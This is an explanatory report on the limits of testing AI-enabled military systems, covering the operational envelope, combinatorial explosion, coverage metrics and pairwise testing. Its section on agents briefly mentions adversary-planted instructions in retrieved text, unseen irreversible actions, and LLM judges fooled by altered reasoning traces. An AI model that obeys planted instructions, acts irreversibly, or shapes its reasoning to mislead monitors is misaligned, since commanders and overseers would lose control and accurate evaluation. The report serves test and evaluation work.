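# Why AI-enabled systems cannot be fully tested across their operational envelope, and where to spend the tests one has

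## What an operational envelope is and how systems are tested across it

An AI-enabled system has at least one component that is a machine-learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in training data rather than hand-written rules. Its operational envelope is the set of conditions in which its owners mean to use it: the missions, users, connected systems, environments and adversaries it may meet. Testers can run the system in only a small fraction of those conditions. Weapons testers, aircraft certifiers, software engineers, developers of automated cars and evaluators of language models all have to decide how to choose that fraction and what they may conclude about the rest. Much of their vocabulary comes from defence.

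Consider a vehicle detector. It takes video from a drone, draws a box around each car, truck or armoured vehicle it finds, and passes the boxes to an analyst. This particular detector is invented, but the type is common. Maven, a project that the US military began in 2017, picks out objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes it in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A small part of what such a detector may have to cope with looks like this:

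| Part of the envelope | A factor | Some of its levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missions | Task | Searching a road network; watching one gate for hours; checking a target before a strike |
| Users | Experience | New analyst; veteran analyst; drone pilot with no imagery training |
| Connected systems | Video link | Full quality; heavily compressed; dropping frames |
| Environment | Light | Midday; dusk; night |
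| Environment | Ground | Desert; forest; snow |
| Adversary | Concealment | None; netting; decoys |

A factor is a condition that testers vary, and a level is one value it takes. A test point is one combination of conditions at which they run the system, such as a new analyst searching a snow-covered road network at dusk for trucks under netting, using a compressed link. The state space is the set of all possible combinations, including sequences of them over time. Sequences matter because some failures can't be seen in a single frame. For example, the detector may find a truck in the open and then lose it when the truck passes under a bridge and comes out behind a bus.

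Testers impose some of this structure. Light varies continuously, for example, and testers choose which range to call "dusk". They won't deliberately vary a factor they didn't think to list, such as dirt on the lens, however much it matters.

### Envelope, design domain, performance and training data

People often use three other ideas in place of the operational envelope, and each can differ from it in ways that change which tests are worth running.

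The operational design domain (ODD), a term from driving and aviation, is the written set of conditions in which the designers intend an automated system to work. Suppose the detector's developer specified daylight, dry weather and altitudes below 4,000 metres, but the unit that receives it watches a smuggling route where traffic moves at dusk. Dusk is then in the operational envelope but outside the ODD. Someone has to extend the design, forbid use at dusk or accept the risk, and a test programme that stays inside the ODD would not inform that choice.

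The performance envelope is the set of conditions in which the system performs acceptably. Nobody can write it down in advance because it depends on how the model turns out. If the owners intend to use the detector over snow, but it misses half of the white-painted trucks there, then white trucks on snow are inside the operational envelope but outside the performance envelope. The main purpose of testing is to find such conditions. Testing also requires an oracle, the testers' term for whatever lets them decide whether the system's behaviour was acceptable. Here the oracle might be a log of the trucks' actual positions.

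The training data may not cover the whole operational envelope. If a developer trains the detector on desert footage and sells it to an army that fights in forests, forest is inside the envelope but outside the training data. The range of the training data is only a clue to the performance envelope, because a model sometimes copes with scenes unlike any it learned from and can fail on familiar ones, for instance where people mislabelled the training footage.

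Official usage of these terms is loose. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, uses "operating envelope", "performance envelope" and "operational space", but its glossary defines none of them. In one passage, the Department wants testers to look for conditions that could push a system outside its expected bounds by prioritising test cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)". Under the definition above, testers would then be prioritising conditions in which the system already works. The Department presumably meant something closer to the operational envelope.

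### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. They test components and then the whole system, often in a laboratory or on an instrumented range, to learn whether it meets its specification and where it breaks. In operational testing, an agency independent of the developer has typical users operate the system in realistic conditions to find out whether they can carry out the mission with it. A detector that finds 95% of the vehicles in stored footage can pass developmental testing but fail operational testing if it raises so many false alarms that analysts ignore its detections. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that technical measures of a module or system may not track operational performance (CNAS, 2025).

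Both kinds of testing are expensive, and design of experiments exists to get more out of few runs. It is a family of statistical methods for choosing test points. A toy case shows how it works. Take three factors with two levels each, which gives eight combinations, and suppose the budget allows four flights:

| Flight | Light | Altitude | Trucks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Midday | Low | Netted |
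| 2 | Midday | High | In the open |
| 3 | Dusk | Low | In the open |
| 4 | Dusk | High | Netted |

To estimate the effect of dusk on the detection rate, the tester compares the average of flights 3 and 4 with the average of flights 1 and 2. The effects of altitude and netting cancel out because each of their levels appears once in each pair. The same four flights can be used to estimate the effects of the other two factors. The tester could instead fly a baseline and then change one factor at a time. That also takes four flights, but each estimate then uses only two of them. If the random error of a single flight has variance σ², each estimate has variance σ²/2 + σ²/2 = σ² under the balanced plan and σ² + σ² = 2σ² under the one-at-a-time plan.

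Running fewer flights makes some effects impossible to separate. Netted trucks appear only in flights 1 and 4, which also pair midday with low altitude and dusk with high altitude. If dusk and high altitude together do harm beyond what each does alone, the tester cannot tell that harm from an effect of netting. The design works well when such interactions are small. Engineers have good reasons to expect small interactions in many physical systems, and they then fit a response surface, a mathematical function that predicts performance at conditions they never ran. The reasons are weaker for learned models. In the 2024 manual, the Department describes AI models as having "difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on the surrounding systems and on operating conditions.

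### What the Pentagon's guidance asks for

In its April 2024 guidance on operational testing, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which led the Pentagon's adoption of AI, said that operational tests cannot completely cover the operational envelope. It added that AI tends to make the problem worse by enlarging envelopes and making performance across them less even. Testers may therefore want to prioritize edge cases and regions where training data are sparse, the office said. For the vehicle detector, that would mean moving some flights from midday over desert to dusk over snow.

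This is guidance rather than an experimental finding, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The claim that tests cannot cover the envelope follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The claim that AI makes performance less even is empirical, and may hold for some models but not others. A learned detector could easily perform more evenly than the hand-coded one it replaced. Whether edges deserve priority depends partly on what the tester wants to know. CNAS (2024) gave similar advice from outside the Pentagon that December, recommending testing under real-world conditions with attention to edge cases and boundary conditions. This agreement adds some support for the guidance, but no measured evidence.

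Manual 5000.101 is more binding and narrower. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent judge of whether new weapons work. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as images with the vehicles already marked. The Director's office called this the most mature area for test procedures. It excluded reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and promised an update once procedures for them mature. The exclusion is not complete, because test plans must still account for "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as a fault of generated content.

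Within that scope, the most concrete rule concerns data. Developers fit the model to a training dataset and tune its settings on a validation dataset from the same population. Developers and testers share a test dataset, which they use to measure the finished model. Operational testers must also keep an independent test dataset that shares no instances with the others, and they may not show it to the developers. A developer who has seen the test data can tailor the model to it, even without meaning to, and the score then no longer indicates how the model will perform on new cases.

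The Department also says the independent dataset should be operationally representative, draw on existing material such as defence planning scenarios, and allow for erroneous inputs. It should take account of the kinds of example the model trained on and add new kinds. It may include synthetic data, and it should grow over time.

A test dataset could satisfy the rule's wording and still overstate the vehicle detector's performance if its footage came from the training flights, because two video frames a second apart are different instances but nearly the same picture. The Department separately requires test plans to describe how the datasets relate, including where the data came from, so a careful reviewer could catch the problem in the plan.

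The Director's office reviews and approves test plans only for programmes on its oversight list. In February 2026 that list held 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on one fast-track acquisition route, according to a GAO audit reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

### Whether the 2024 documents still stand

Both documents appear to remain in place in December 2026, though this is more certain for the manual. In July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), still carried 5000.101 with its original date and no recorded change, and no replacement has been made public since. A copy of CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page from the same month still offered the operational test framework, alongside companion frameworks for models, systems integration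 and human users. By late November the office had become the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" as the official term for AI. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that it had also removed much of the detail from its website. The office promised that existing programmes would continue, but its announcement, as reported, did not mention the test guidance.

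Newer documents supplement these two without replacing them. The Department issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September, and both cover developmental testing. The most likely successor is a framework that Congress ordered in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act. The framework is due by 1 June 2027 and must include department-wide procedures for testing AI models, with no exception for generative ones.

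Until then, the exclusion of generative AI leaves a large gap, because the US military already uses it. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added the two models to its internal portal in August 2026. Maven has changed too. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first day of its 2026 campaign against Iran. They argue that testing a model once and deploying it indefinitely suited fixed models that do one task, but does not suit models that do many tasks and keep changing.

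Testers also face growing time pressure. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, called for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

Even for the systems it covers, the manual does not call for a test at every point. The Department of Defense requires testers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, gather evidence, and justify their conclusions about its performance throughout those conditions, including the ones they did not test. For the vehicle detector, that justification depends on four questions. The first is how many combinations the complete table of factors contains. The second is what counts as covering them, since two testers can both report 90% coverage and mean different sets of conditions.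 The third is what testers may infer about dusk over snow from one flight at midday over snow and another at dusk over desert. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), holds that comprehensive testing of a large state space is feasible only when testers can describe the performance envelope well enough to interpolate between test points, and that machine learning lacks the underlying theory for it. The fourth is where to fly first. A sample that mirrors ordinary use will contain few edge cases, but results from a sample full of edge cases must be corrected to give the failure rate that users should expect.

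## How large the space of conditions is

Complete testing means running a system at least once in every combination of conditions it may meet. The argument that nobody can do this for an AI-enabled system starts from three premises. First, each new factor makes the number of combinations several times larger. Second, testers cannot simply infer how the system will behave in an untested combination from how it behaved in tested ones. Third, the budget covers tests of only a minute fraction of the combinations. If all three are true, testers will leave most combinations untried and will not know for certain how the system would behave in them.

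A few tests can be enough for a large space of conditions if engineers understand how the system works. A pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers accepts about 10¹⁶ pairs, but its maker needs to try only a few because engineers understand the adding circuit. The Institute for Defense Analyses roadmap *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) describes two options: test every scenario, or test some and generalise to the rest. It argues that generalising works for aircraft because engineers know from aerodynamics which factors drive performance. A few flights near the edge of the flight envelope therefore support conclusions about the middle.

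Testers who cannot inspect how a model works cannot be sure that it responds to the factors they varied. A detector that seems to work at dusk may be responding to the long shadows in the test footage, in which case it would fail on a cloudy evening. Porter and colleagues compare a landmine with a robot sentry that shoots at enemies who come too close. The two do much the same job, but testers know exactly what sets off a pressure mine, so they can predict its behaviour in places where they never tested it.

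### Counting the combinations

The vehicle detector's table of conditions had six factors with three levels each, which makes 3⁶ = 729 combinations. At one live run an hour, day and night, a test team would need a month to cover them. If the team adds six more factors that the table left out (altitude, viewing angle, haze, traffic, vehicle type and camera model) and gives every factor four levels, there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 combinations, and the same team would need about 1,900 years. A simulator that completes a million runs a day would need 17 days.

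| Factors at four levels | Combinations | One live run an hour | A million simulated runs a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4,096 | 171 days | 6 minutes |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | 1,900 years | 17 days |
| 14 | 268,435,456 | 31,000 years | 9 months |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 125 million years | 3,000 years |
| 30 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 130 trillion years | 3 billion years |

Simulation allows testers to cover more factors, but there is still a limit. In a year, live testing can cover every combination of six of these factors, and the simulator can cover every combination of fourteen. A simulator a thousand times faster would reach nineteen, because each additional factor requires four times the speed. Thirty factors is a reasonable number for a military system once testers count its users, its data links and the enemy.

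The space of conditions is even larger when several systems work together. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a satellite network. The network's condition depends on each satellite's type and position, whether an adversary has damaged it or compromised its software, and its links to the other satellites and to the ground. Lanus and colleagues point out that the number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of agents. For illustration, if five factors with three levels each describe one satellite, it has 243 possible states. Two satellites have 59,049 combined states, and ten have about 7 × 10²³, not counting weather or targets.

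### What the count leaves out

These figures are based on a handful of levels for each factor, but light, distance and speed vary continuously. If the detector's testers use eight levels per factor instead of four, the twelve-factor count rises to about 6.9 × 10¹⁰ and the simulator needs 188 years instead of 17 days. The Department of Defense warns in its 2025 guidebook that the behaviour of learned systems can be highly nonlinear, so test points may have to be closer together and cover a wider range than in the usual experimental designs.

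Testing only a coarse selection of conditions can miss failures. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) put 1,500 questions about pictures to four openly available models while degrading the picture and the wording together. It used five kinds of picture change, such as blur, and five kinds of wording change, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 joint conditions for every question. An engineer short of time might test only the 25 combinations at full strength. Among questions that passed the clean version, each change alone and all 25 of those combinations, the two Qwen models in the study still failed 14.1% and 11.4% at some other combination. Strength is probably not the whole explanation, because Wan and Wang generated each level separately, so a strong typing error could fall on a different letter from a weak one.

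Each combination of levels covers many possible raw inputs. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, or roughly 10³⁰¹⁰. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera will ever record, but "dusk, forest, trucks under netting" still describes an immense number of different frames, and testers will film only a few. The rest matter because the model may not treat them all alike. The Department of Defense lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

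Many models also give different answers to the same input, so one run per combination is not enough. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 recent language models 544 questions that most people find easy, six times each. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants, and their strictest measure requires four correct answers out of four on every variant in a family. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall on that measure came from questions that a model got right only some of the time. Running each combination ten times would extend the simulator's 17 days to five and a half months.

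Turning off a model's deliberate randomness reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. Wan and Wang set their models to always choose the most likely next word. When they reran the Qwen models' failures, about 10% did not recur. They also reran passing cases, of which 0.3% failed for one model and 0.6% for the other.

The space grows again if conditions can change during a mission. If they can change once, and any of the 16.8 million combinations can follow any other, there are 2.8 × 10¹⁴ two-stage missions, and the simulator needs 770,000 years to run them all. The order of events can also matter. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) considers three image changes, each at one of six severities, including none. There are 216 combinations if the order of the changes makes no difference and 916 if it does.

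Finally, the system changes, and a test result applies to the version that produced it. The Department of Defense expects learned systems to be retrained continuously, which makes fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". Commercial models change especially fast. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in their November results came out after that. They had used another model to calibrate the questions, but its provider withdrew it before the evaluation and redirected its traffic to a successor. A team with a product built on the old model would have had a different system to test without changing anything itself. A single 17-day sweep would take more than half of the Department of War's 30-day target for fielding new models.

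With eight levels per factor and ten repeats, the simulator takes about 1,900 years to run the twelve-factor sweep for each version of the model, as long as the live team needed at the start.

### Each run needs a verdict

Every run also needs an oracle to judge the result. If a person takes one minute to judge each of the 16.8 million runs, the judging will take about 140 working years. In a simulator, judging the vehicle detector's output takes almost no effort, because the program records where it put every truck. On a live range, somebody has to log the trucks' positions. There may be no record of the right answer for the analyst's decision to report or ignore a vehicle.

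*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes the missing oracle as one of the overarching problems in testing learned models. One workaround it describes is metamorphic testing, in which testers check a relation between two outputs instead of checking either against the truth. For example, slightly brightening a frame should not make a detector miss a truck it found before. The method catches inconsistency with little effort, but it passes a detector that misses the truck in both frames.

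Oracles are often wrong, too, even for easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues started with 251 families of questions that people could reliably solve and discarded 115 after an audit. The reasons included ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, problems with the automatic grader and variants that had changed the task. Wan and Wang used a small language model to grade answers that did not exactly match a reference. When they reviewed 71 recorded failures by hand, they could fully support 57.

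Grading errors matter more as systems improve. If a model fails in 0.5% of runs and the grader wrongly marks another 0.5% as failures, the measured failure rate is double the true one. A tester who accepts a less accurate grader in order to do more runs may therefore learn less from them.

### Agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing for itself what to look up and which tools to use. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether established test methods can support confidence in such systems.

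The analysis is a review and includes no experiments. It extracts 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identifies what each practice assumes about the system under test. It also draws on interviews with a dozen experts chosen through personal contacts. Its conclusion that agents weaken all eight of the assumptions it found is mostly an inference from how agents work. It acknowledges that classified programmes may already have answers that public documents don't show.

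Testers can judge a detector one output at a time, but they have to judge an agent on its trajectory, the whole chain of steps from the order it receives to the result. An agent that picks one of ten tools at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of tools, without counting the different instructions it could give each tool. Each step depends on the one before, so a small early difference can send two runs with the same starting point down different paths. The final answer may also look fine even when there was a problem along the way, such as an irreversible action.

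Three of the assumptions Richard and colleagues identify concern whether testers can specify the system well enough to derive tests from the specification. In one of their scenarios, which helps explain all three, an agent tracks the status of military units across a theatre of operations and proposes new assignments for them to the commander.

Testers can list every unit and data feed, but they cannot list every proposal that an agent might build from them, so they cannot rely on their initial approach of dividing its possible behaviour into classes and trying one example from each. Suppose the agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and also proposes reassigning, an hour before the attack, the unit that screens the main attacking force. A conventional scheme files both under "unit reassignment" and samples one. If the sample is the maintenance unit, the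 test passes and the testers don't learn that the agent would leave the attacking force unscreened.

They also assume they can specify the inputs when they design the test, but this agent decides which reporting systems, logistics feeds and communications networks to query. If the testers cut a communications link, the agent may turn to other sources. A change in its advice could then come from the lost link or from the new sources, and the testers would need many repeated runs to separate the two. The text the agent retrieves may even contain instructions planted by an adversary, which a check on the format of the data would not catch.

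The remaining assumption is that testers know before deployment which platforms, services and tools the system will exchange data with. In the scenario, the agent takes in more units as they come under the commander's authority and starts making recommendations about them, so the configuration the testers certified is no longer current.

An agent's memory can also change its behaviour after testing. In another scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a naval task group and hands it over from one watch to the next. It passes on its own earlier inferences along with observations, without marking which is which. Those stored inferences affect what it does next, and they weren't there when testers examined it. Normal practice doesn't prompt a retest, because the software version hasn't changed.

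Test results are also harder to judge. Reading every trajectory is slow, so developers increasingly use language models as judges. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They think these judges are better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

A tester can count the detector's possible conditions, 4¹², and see how far short the test budget falls. For an agent with open-ended tools and a growing memory, there may be no such total. Developers can restore one by fixing the list of tools and wiping the memory between sessions, but this removes much of what makes the agent useful. Richard and colleagues think narrower assurances remain possible if the methods mature, such as trusting an agent for one defined role in one defined context. They ran no tests,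 so they can't say how often a real command agent would stray from the trajectories its testers had seen.

### Whether the space is really that large

The most obvious objection is that many combinations cannot occur. Snow does not lie on the ground in extreme heat, and a drone with no video link sends no compressed video. Testers call these exclusions constraints, and Lanus and colleagues describe tools that accept them when generating test plans. The objection applies to learned models as much as to any other system, because it is about the world the system works in.

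How much constraints help depends on the size of the space. If every factor has four levels, ruling out one pair of levels from two different factors removes a sixteenth of the combinations. If constraints removed 99% of the twelve-factor space, live testing would take 19 years instead of 1,900, and the simulator would finish in four hours. If they removed 99.9% of the thirty-factor space, the simulator would still need about three million years.

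Unrealistic combinations are also hard to identify. Arif and colleagues scored distorted images for realism and found that one with four changes looked plausible, while another with three changes and the same total severity probably did not. They leave the threshold to experts in each application. In a military setting, an adversary also has a strong incentive to create combinations that do not occur naturally.

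Another objection is that only a few factors matter at a time. There is good evidence for this in conventional software. Chandrasekaran and colleagues summarise studies in which interactions among six or fewer factors triggered most failures, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) builds on the same finding. If it also held for AI-enabled systems, testers could cover every combination of values within each small group of factors, rather than every combination of all the factors. The number of tests would grow only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

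The best evidence that it does carry over comes from Arif and colleagues. They measured the accuracy of four image classifiers and one language classifier under each change alone and each pair of changes, then trained a second model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four changes at once. If changes acted independently, their accuracies could simply be multiplied, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate changes would give 0.504 under all three. The second model can also learn where that rule fails. Its overall error was below 7%, and using its predictions reduced computation by 60–80%. The error was larger where all three changes were severe, reaching 0.109 in the worst case. Arif and colleagues warn that the predictions may be wrong when three changes interact in a way that does not show up in any pair.

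Wan and Wang's findings are compatible with those of Arif and colleagues, although they look like the opposite. Arif and colleagues predicted average accuracy over a dataset, while Wan and Wang counted the questions with at least one failure. Among the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly in their clean form and under all 40 single changes, 29% and 26% failed under at least one combination of a picture change and a wording change. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the individual runs on those questions failed. A prediction of 99.5% accuracy for the Qwen combinations would therefore have been almost exactly right, but it would not have shown that more than a quarter of the questions could fail.

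A standard plan that covers every pair of values, using 25 runs per question, found only 53% and 57% of the affected questions. It treats the kind of picture change, its strength, the kind of wording change and its strength as four factors. A tester could instead treat "light blur" as one value of a single picture factor, and do the same for wording. The same failures would then involve just two factors, but covering every pair would take all 400 runs. Whether only a few factors matter therefore depends partly on how the tester describes the conditions. These models were small by 2026 standards, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

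Some theoretical work supports more optimism. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that if a vision model represents concepts such as colour and shape as separate parts that add together, it needs to see only two combinations per concept value to handle all the combinations it has not seen. For thirty factors with four values each, that is at most 240 combinations out of 10¹⁸. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports strong evidence of this structure in CLIP and SigLIP, two families of models that relate images to text. But the proof concerns what a model learns when the structure is exact, and real models only approximate it. For now, the few-factors objection seems sound for estimating a learned model's average performance but unsafe for ruling out individual failures.

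One test can stand for thousands of inputs only if the system treats those inputs alike. In hand-written software there is often good reason to believe it does. For example, a program that charges postage by weight band handles every parcel between one and two kilograms with the same line of code. A learned model has no such line, so testers have to measure whether it treats similar inputs alike.

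The question families in *Humanity's First Exam* directly test whether models fail because they lack a skill. Each family has four versions of one simple task, with changes such as different names or a rearranged picture. A model that lacks the skill should tend to fail the whole family. Among the twelve best models, failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others. In 61–85% of the families where a model made any mistake, it made all its mistakes on a single version and got the other three right every time. If failures on the four versions had been unrelated, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon would have met the strictest measure on 77.4% of families, close to the 80.5% it actually achieved.

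Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so their set over-represents weak spots, and results on ordinary inputs may well be more uniform. But when several models failed in the same family of questions, they tended to fail on the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version drew wrong answers in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three versions combined. There may therefore be classes of inputs that models handle alike, but with boundaries that people can't see from the task. Until testers can find those boundaries, a pass on one input in a class they defined themselves is weak evidence about the others.

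## What it means to cover the envelope

Coverage is a fraction: the number of conditions that the tests touched, divided by the number in some set that the testers decided to count. Suppose a team runs the vehicle detector at 40 test points, chosen so that every pair of values from any two of its twelve four-level factors turns up at least once. The team could truthfully report any figure in the last column:

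| What the team counts | How many there are | Share touched by the 40 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels of single factors | 48 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 1,056 | 100% |
| Triples of values | 14,080 | At most 62.5% |
| Four-way combinations | 126,720 | At most 15.6% |
| Complete combinations | 16,777,216 | 0.00024% |

A coverage figure therefore means little until the team names the set it counted.

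### Bins, combinations and internal units

To measure bin coverage, testers divide the range of each factor into intervals called bins. Altitude, for example, might have one bin for every 500 metres. Each combination of one bin from every factor is a cell, and the cells together form a grid. If k factors have b₁, b₂, …, b_k bins, the grid has b₁ × b₂ × … × b_k cells. Bin coverage is the fraction of these cells that contain at least one test point. Testers usually remove impossible cells before calculating this fraction.

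The result depends heavily on bin width. If every factor has a single bin, the first test covers the whole grid. Halving the width of every bin on twelve factors multiplies the number of cells by 4,096. Some testers report bin coverage for each factor separately, which is a much weaker standard, since four tests are enough to include all 48 levels of the detector's factors.

Testers who use t-way coverage count the combinations of values that any t factors can take together. For a set of tests D, let Dᵗ be the set of valid t-way combinations that appear in at least one test, and let Uᵗ be the set of all valid t-way combinations. Then, in the notation of *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*,

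CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where the bars mean "the number of members of". If t is 1, this is the factor-by-factor check. If t equals the number of factors, it is bin coverage of the whole grid.

*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) gives a small example. It describes an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl by whether they have hair, whether they bear live young, and whether they live in the ocean or the woods. These three yes-or-no features form three pairs, and each pair can take four combinations of values, for twelve in total. The four animals cover ten of them, so two-way coverage is 83%. The missing combinations are a hairy animal that lays eggs, such as a platypus, and an ocean animal that lays eggs, such as a sea turtle.

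Structural coverage counts parts of the model instead of conditions in the world. Programmers have long measured the share of a program's lines that their tests execute. A neural network consists of units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on an output. In the simplest version, a unit counts as covered once some test pushes its output above a chosen threshold, and coverage is the share of units covered. More elaborate versions count ranges of output, or combinations of units in the same layer.

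### Covering every pair

The detector's twelve factors form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. Each pair can take 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 66 × 16 = 1,056 value pairs. A single test sets all twelve factors at once, so it covers 66 value pairs, one from each pair of factors. Covering every value pair therefore takes at least 1,056 / 66 = 16 tests. The factors also form 220 triples, each with 64 combinations of values, which makes 14,080 value triples. One test covers 220 of them, so covering them all takes at least 64 tests.

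If k factors have v levels each, there are C(k, t) × vᵗ combinations of size t, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. Each test covers C(k, t) of these combinations, so covering them all takes at least vᵗ tests, however many factors there are.

A set of tests reaches that minimum only if no value pair appears twice. With four-level factors, this is possible for at most five factors, so twelve factors need more than 16 tests. A covering array is a table of tests that contains every t-way combination. The four-flight plan for three two-level factors was a small covering array in which each flight covered a different three of the twelve value pairs.

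Finding small covering arrays is a research field of its own. In one example with 20 inputs of ten values each, covering every pair of values takes at least 100 tests, and a tool from the 1990s did it in 180. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that software can usually get within two or three times the minimum. By that rule, 40 tests should comfortably cover the detector's pairs.

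If a failure always occurs when some combination of t or fewer values is present, a covering array of strength t will trigger it. Lanus and colleagues point out that the array may not reveal the cause. When the detector misses a truck in one of the 40 tests, any of the 66 value pairs in that test could be responsible. The team can rule out the pairs that also appear in passing tests, but if several remain, it would need more runs to distinguish them.

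### The evidence from ordinary software

The case for t-way coverage is that most failures need only a few conditions. If failures were scattered at random among the 16.8 million complete combinations, forty tests would cover very little. Kuhn, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested this idea with Wallace and Gallo of NASA, using 329 error reports from a large data-management system that NASA was building. They worked out how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure, then compared the results with earlier studies of other software.

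Across very different programs, most of the failures studied depended on only one or two conditions. In medical devices recalled over 15 years, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws that the researchers could analyse, and none of those flaws needed more than four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Some famous failures needed only one condition. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed because it had a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, and a zero in a database field disabled the USS Yorktown, an American warship.

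Researchers now call this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* advises testing all four-way to six-way combinations. The agency describes this as "effectively exhaustive" but warns that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect. In 2016, Kacker and Kuhn wrote in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that nobody had yet reported a failure involving more than six variables. For the detector, six-way coverage would take at least 4,096 tests, or about six months of live runs instead of 1,900 years.

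The evidence is good but incomplete, because only 109 of the 342 medical recalls came with enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure. A failure that needs nine conditions at once is hard to reproduce, so it is more likely to be among the recalls that lack this detail. If complex failures escape testing, they should be more common in products already in use than in systems still under development. Kuhn and colleagues found the reverse, although they had few systems to compare.

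They also limited their conclusion to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events and whose inputs take a small number of distinct values. For continuous inputs, testers must first group values they expect the program to treat alike. The vehicle detector doesn't meet either condition well, since many of its factors are continuous and some of its failures depend on the order of events.

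### Whether the rule carries over to learned models

A plausible reason the interaction rule holds in hand-written software is that programmers write branches, and a branch usually checks a few variables. NIST gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. A test that meets both conditions reaches the faulty branch whatever the other inputs are.

A learned model has no such branches. Its output depends on many inputs together, and Lanus and Freeman note that a task in which a single feature predicts the answer generally doesn't require AI. This removes the main reason to expect that a learned model's failures need only a few conditions, though it doesn't prove that they need many.

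A failure can depend on many factors at once even when no two of them interact in a complicated way. Suppose the detector reports a truck whenever its confidence is above 0.5. In clear conditions its confidence is 0.95, and dusk, snow, netting, haze and heavy compression each lower it by 0.1. The detector still finds the truck with any four of these present, at a confidence of 0.55, but misses it with all five, at 0.45. The 40 tests that cover every pair include at most 40 of the 1,024 combinations of those five factors, so they would very probably leave this one out. A team that also recorded the confidence score would at least see confidence falling toward the threshold.

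The system closest to AI in the older evidence is Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. People wrote its knowledge by hand, so it was not a learned model. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of two classes of flaw in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Wan and Wang tested two learned models, both Qwen models, using a plan that covered pairs of changes to pictures and wording. The plan found little more than half of the questions that the models could fail under some combination of those changes.

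Randomness weakens the guarantee further. A covering array is certain to expose a failure only if the failure happens every time the combination occurs. If the detector misses trucks in 10% of runs at some combination, one run there has a 90% chance of passing, and ten runs have a 35% chance of all passing.

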